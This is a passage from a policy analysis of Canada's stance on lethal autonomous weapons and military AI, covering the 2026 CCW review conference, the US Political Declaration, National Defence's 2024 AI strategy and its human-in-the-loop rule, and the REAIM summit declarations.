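Canada was almost certainly in neither group. Martin wrote after the March session that Canada's position was neutral and urged it to begin supporting the negotiations, advice that would make no sense if Canada had already joined either group.

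Canada's own statements in these months supported the process but did not say what it should lead to. In October 2025, Canada told the General Assembly that it was "encouraged by progress" in the Group and that all weapons, including LAWS, must comply with humanitarian law. The CCW's parties met in November for only 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*), so Canada had to file its speech as a working paper (Canada 2025).

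In that paper Canada praised the Group's "incremental progress" and called for "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. "Meaningful human control" is the campaigners' phrase, and Canada had usually preferred "appropriate human involvement". But adding "where it is required" removes much of the difference between the two, since it leaves open when control is required. Canada was bolder about incendiary weapons, suggesting that states consider whether the existing protocol was still adequate, a question it did not raise about the law on autonomous weapons.

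Martin calls Canada's ambiguity "understandable" but argues that the time for it had passed. The Group's mandate was about to expire, and many people saw the November 2026 review conference as the CCW's last chance to produce significant limits. He writes that militaries had arguably already used AI targeting and weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. He thinks the rolling text matches what Canada had said it wanted on human control and humanitarian law. He also thinks Canada's working papers and its history of making humanitarian treaties equipped it to lead.

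His point about consistency is hard to rebut. A government that agrees with the substance of a draft gives up little by agreeing to negotiate on it, and it can still refuse to sign the result. The growing number of supporters matters less than he suggests, because a single objection can block a decision in that body whether 42 states support it or 70.

In 2024, Canada asked what a treaty would add. Martin answers that weapons with little or no human control cannot comply with humanitarian law in all circumstances, so states need rules written for them. But Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer and government national security lawyer, told Reevely that existing law is adequate for holding people accountable for individual decisions. She reasons that whoever gives a machine the freedom to attack remains responsible for what it does. She conceded, however,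 that a second American strike in September 2025, on survivors from an alleged drug boat, had shaken her faith that US forces would follow the law. Her argument also concerns blame after an attack, whereas a treaty would mainly try to prevent certain attacks.

### The 2026 review conference

The Group finished its work on time, adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of in den Bosch's remarks to a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). States had agreed on a set of elements "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument, and had still not decided whether the rules should be binding.

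At the review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Canada did not join them, although it had written about bias with three of the seven and is a NATO ally of Belgium.

The proposal failed. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

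Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the parties kept the talks going and moved from listing elements to working on an accord, but they gave themselves two more years and did not resolve the main dispute.

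It is unclear what Canada said in Geneva that week. The Associated Press story, which the Canadian broadcasters CTV and BNN Bloomberg carried, reports no Canadian statement for or against the seven-country proposal.

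## The defence AI strategy and the voluntary declarations

Canada avoided backing a treaty in Geneva, but it readily accepted voluntary commitments on military AI elsewhere. The main one is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States developed and presented at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Canada endorsed the declaration later that year, and its defence department published an AI strategy in 2024, but neither document bans any weapons.

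### What the Declaration asks of states

States that endorse the Declaration accept ten measures. They should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use military AI lawfully, and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems. States should also try to minimise unintended bias. People who use AI or approve its use need enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever a machine recommends. Each system should have a well-defined use and be rigorously tested for it throughout its life. States should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

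Most of these measures apply to far more than weapons. "Military AI capabilities" include payroll and recruitment software, according to Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration. He and Jenks explain that it targets "unintended" bias because an armed force may want some biases, such as favouring people with language skills for promotion. They add that only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems, so outsiders would have to rely on the state's own account.

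The Declaration is not legally binding and adds nothing to international law. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about the steps they have taken, but no one checks whether they have taken them.

The text also does not require a person to approve a target. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, Carleton law professor Leah West (2024) writes that the drafters asked for "appropriate care", a phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. She adds that they used neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate human judgment", and did not address where in the loop a human must be.

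An army could therefore use the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, and still follow every measure if it had tested the drone, reviewed its legality and trained the people who launch it. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons might well cover it.

### Canada's working group

Canada and 30 other countries had joined the United States in endorsing the Declaration by 1 November 2023, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The announcement does not show which minister or official took the decision.

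In March 2024 delegates from 60 countries met near Washington to discuss how to put the Declaration into practice. They set up three working groups, as Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which was to work out what "appropriate care", auditable documentation and adequate training require. The United States and Bahrain led the group on testing and safeguards, and Austria led the group on oversight, including legal reviews and bias.

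National Defence helped fund West's paper, which she wrote to support Canada's work in the group. Since she considered existing law adequate on accountability, she saw the harder task as defining what commanders need before they can fairly be held responsible for an AI system. She identified predictability, training and discipline, and recommended that Canada write these requirements into its military doctrine.

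That would be worth doing with or without a treaty, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do would struggle to judge whether an attack is lawful. It is unclear what the working group produced or whether Canada followed her advice.

### A strategy for becoming "AI-enabled"

The Department of National Defence (2024) aimed to make itself and the armed forces "AI-enabled" by 2030. In the foreword, General Wayne Eyre, the chief of the defence staff, and Bill Matthews, the department's top civil servant, wrote that allies were adopting AI rapidly and that Canada had to be able to sense, decide and act at the same pace, or lose its "credibility and relevance as a fighting force".

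Canada was starting from well behind in military AI. The strategy describes the department's AI work as "fragmented", with each command working on its own and no roadmap to coordinate investment. Data literacy was low, and some members of the forces thought specialising in AI would hurt their careers. The projects on display included a navy system that predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time, with some false alarms, and a prototype chatbot that answers questions about military dress policy.

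These are very different from autonomous weapons, but the officials also expected AI to help the forces in combat, where it would let them "monitor, predict, target" and respond to an adversary faster. They wanted early efforts to focus on military operations and the work that supports them.

They organised the plan into five "lines of effort":

- fielding AI, with a new AI Centre to coordinate the work
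- managing change
- ethics, safety and trust
- talent and training
- partnerships with allies, industry and universities

Under the strategy's line of effort on ethics, safety and trust, project teams must give ethical and security concerns the same weight as technical ones, from a system's design to its retirement. They must justify and document any decision to use AI to support human judgement, and make sure someone can trace and explain the final decision. New systems must comply with Canadian and international law and with military instruments such as the rules of engagement. In 2024 the department also promised ethics principles, operating practices and a risk framework, which the AI Centre had yet to write.

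By contrast, the plan for managing change calls for more tolerance of risk and failure, and for decisions about AI to be made at "the lowest appropriate level". The officials meant experiments in protected settings, which is reasonable, but they did not explain how the department would keep that attitude out of systems that can kill people.

### The human in the loop

The strategy's guiding principles contain its clearest limit on weapons. Human involvement may be minimal in low-risk uses of AI, but applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". This is firmer than the 2017 defence policy, in which the government promised only "appropriate human involvement".

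How much firmer this is depends on what "in the loop" means, which the strategy does not define. In the usual sense, a person in the loop authorises each use of force, so Canadian forces could not use the Harpy. On a looser reading, a person would only have to launch the weapon, and the Harpy would be acceptable. The stricter reading could also rule out the automatic Phalanx gun on Canada's frigates. However, the rule may not cover the Phalanx, because the department defines AI as a computer's ability to do things such as reasoning, learning and self-improvement, which an older gun probably does not do.

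The 2024 strategy does not mention autonomous weapons as a category. Project Ploughshares had already complained, in *More clarity on Canada's views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed*, that the country's defence policy mentioned them only once. The strategy's examples of "robotics and autonomous systems" are remotely piloted surveillance, bomb disposal robots and cybersecurity. Its international aims are to develop "standards, norms and confidence-building measures" with other countries. It does not mention that Canada had ever wanted a ban. This is partly because National Defence wrote the strategy, while Global Affairs Canada leads on treaties. But a ban would have restricted what National Defence could develop and use, so one might expect the strategy to mention it at least briefly.

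Several critics wanted clearer limits. Allen-Rawding wrote that Canada had not made clear in international discussions how much human involvement is sufficient. A 2025 article in Policy Options proposed that humans decide on every potentially lethal action, with enough time and information to stop it. This would improve on requiring only a human "in the loop", because a soldier with two seconds to approve a computer's suggestion would meet that requirement while having little control. The article also proposed that suppliers give event logs and explanations to independent reviewers whenever something goes wrong.

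Advocates of autonomous systems have also asked for clearer rules. The CDA Institute's *Force Development* (2026) reported on discussions in which participants concluded that Canada must adapt its lines of legal and ethical accountability to autonomous systems, and that it risked "falling critically behind its peers and adversaries".

### Civilian rules that stop short of defence

The Trudeau government's main attempt at a general AI law, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the minister of national defence. The act was part of Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, and covered high-impact systems, mainly in the private sector. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada has since chosen "targeted laws" over comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Council on Foreign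 Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the public service, has also issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making for federal departments. The defence strategy lists it among the policies that new AI systems must follow where it applies. The directive concerns administrative decisions, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. It might apply to some personnel decisions at National Defence, but not to the choice of a target.

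The strategy acknowledged that some defence uses of AI "may fall outside" Treasury Board policy, and it predicted that the gap between the technology and the rules would widen. Where no rule applied, the department's branches were to develop guidance together. National Defence would in effect set its own limits, subject to the law of armed conflict and to outside review of whatever the review bodies could see. Martin concluded in 2026 that Canada had not enacted "any meaningful domestic constraints" on military AI adoption or the development of autonomous weapons.

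### Blair in Seoul, Marijan in Ottawa

The United States presented its Declaration in The Hague in 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each REAIM summit produces its own non-binding document, separate from the American one. Canada supported the first document and was among 61 countries that endorsed the second, a "blueprint for action", in Seoul in September 2024.

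Bill Blair, Trudeau's defence minister, described the 2030 goal in a speech in Seoul and said that Canada would use AI to "improve the work of our military personnel but not to replace it", according to Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military*. Humans, he said, would "always remain at the forefront of significant decisions". This is vaguer than his department's strategy, which requires a human in the loop whenever lethal force is involved. But one would not expect exact definitions in a speech, and Blair does not seem to have been announcing a change.

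The Seoul document's one firm principle is that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". It also calls for safeguards against malfunctions and biased data, and for humans to be able to understand and explain what AI systems produce. The report of Blair's remarks does not mention a ban on any weapon.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told the Commons defence committee that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" of the international discussion on autonomous weapons and contributed little, according to openparliament.ca. She partly blamed a lack of resources and capacity at Global Affairs Canada and National Defence. Canada did have the capacity, however, to lead a working group for the Declaration.

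Marijan thought Canada could lead alongside its allies at the summits, because these bring together diplomats, academics and industry. She wanted it to engage more both there and in the talks on autonomous weapons. She made the case with more exasperation in Project Ploughshares' *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?*, writing that she had been watching Canada's "lack of engagement" for eight years although its experts were keen to take part.

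### Whether voluntary norms replaced the ban

None of this strictly contradicts the 2019 instruction. Trudeau asked his foreign minister to seek a ban on one class of weapon, which does not include software that predicts engine failures. States that endorse the Declaration agree to promote its measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" in other forums, so Canada remained free to argue for a treaty in Geneva.

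Other countries used that freedom. Belgium and Ireland had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023, and Austria led one of its working groups, yet all three proposed opening treaty negotiations in Geneva in November 2026. Canada could have done the same. It would have given up little by seeking a ban, since it already forbade its own forces to use lethal AI without a human in the loop.

Critics of voluntary norms reply that in practice these norms take the place of a ban, because they give governments something to sign and occupy the few diplomats who work on the subject. West, who is sympathetic to the Declaration, describes it as an effort to move discussion "away from the debate over the need to ban LAWS". Breaking Defense likewise said the American campaign sought safety standards "without prohibiting their use entirely". If the aim was to move discussion away from a ban, it seems to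 have suited Canada, which helped lead work on the Declaration while questioning what a treaty would add.

The Declaration cannot have caused Trudeau to drop the ban, because he left it out of his foreign minister's instructions in December 2021, 14 months before the United States presented the Declaration. But the Declaration may have made the ban easier to leave aside, because Canada could then point to work it was doing on military AI.

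### After Trudeau

National Defence has made progress on the organisational part of its strategy. It set up the AI Centre in the summer of 2024, while Trudeau was still in office. Its June 2026 update, *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future*, described an inventory of AI projects, governance frameworks, playbooks and an annual conference. The inventory directly addresses the fragmentation that officials had found two years earlier. The update does not mention lethal force or autonomous weapons, and it gives no figures on how close the department is to its 2030 goal.

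Canada does not appear to have adopted a specific rule on autonomy in weapons, though it had said it was committed to seeking a ban. It has published nothing comparable to the public directive that the United States, which opposes a ban, has had since 2012. Steene and Jenks note that the directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions.

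*Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the government's response to a 2024 UN resolution on military AI, stressed "the centrality of maintaining human control and oversight". The paper is undated and may come from Trudeau's last months or Carney's first. Canada argued that AI could help forces obey the law by reducing human error, and asked that future resolutions pay more attention to operators who rely too much on AI. It did not call for a ban, but the resolution covered military AI in general, so the omission means less than it would in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

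Under Carney, Canada endorsed *Pathways to Action*, the document from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It is more practical than its predecessors, with recommendations on legal reviews, audit trails and incident reporting, but it prohibits nothing. It provides that AI used to support decisions should not replace human judgement, but makes the degree of human involvement depend on the context, the function and the risks.

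The United States and China did not endorse the A Coruña declaration, although the United States had supported both earlier documents. Of the 85 states that attended the summit, 40 had endorsed the text by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research school. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Canada was therefore willing to differ from the United States on military AI, at least over a voluntary text that its main European allies also supported.

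It is unclear whether the United States still supports its own Declaration. It is not known to have withdrawn, but according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), the Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks, although it still talks to allies. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Domestic policy may have changed less. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that places responsibility for AI within the military chain of command. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw considerable continuity with the Biden administration's approach to responsibility, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

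The work that Canada helped to lead seems to have faded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the Declaration's capacity-building as "previously done", and suggests that middle powers move it into the REAIM summits and continue with or without the United States and China. But the A Coruña summit ended with no indication of another in 2027.
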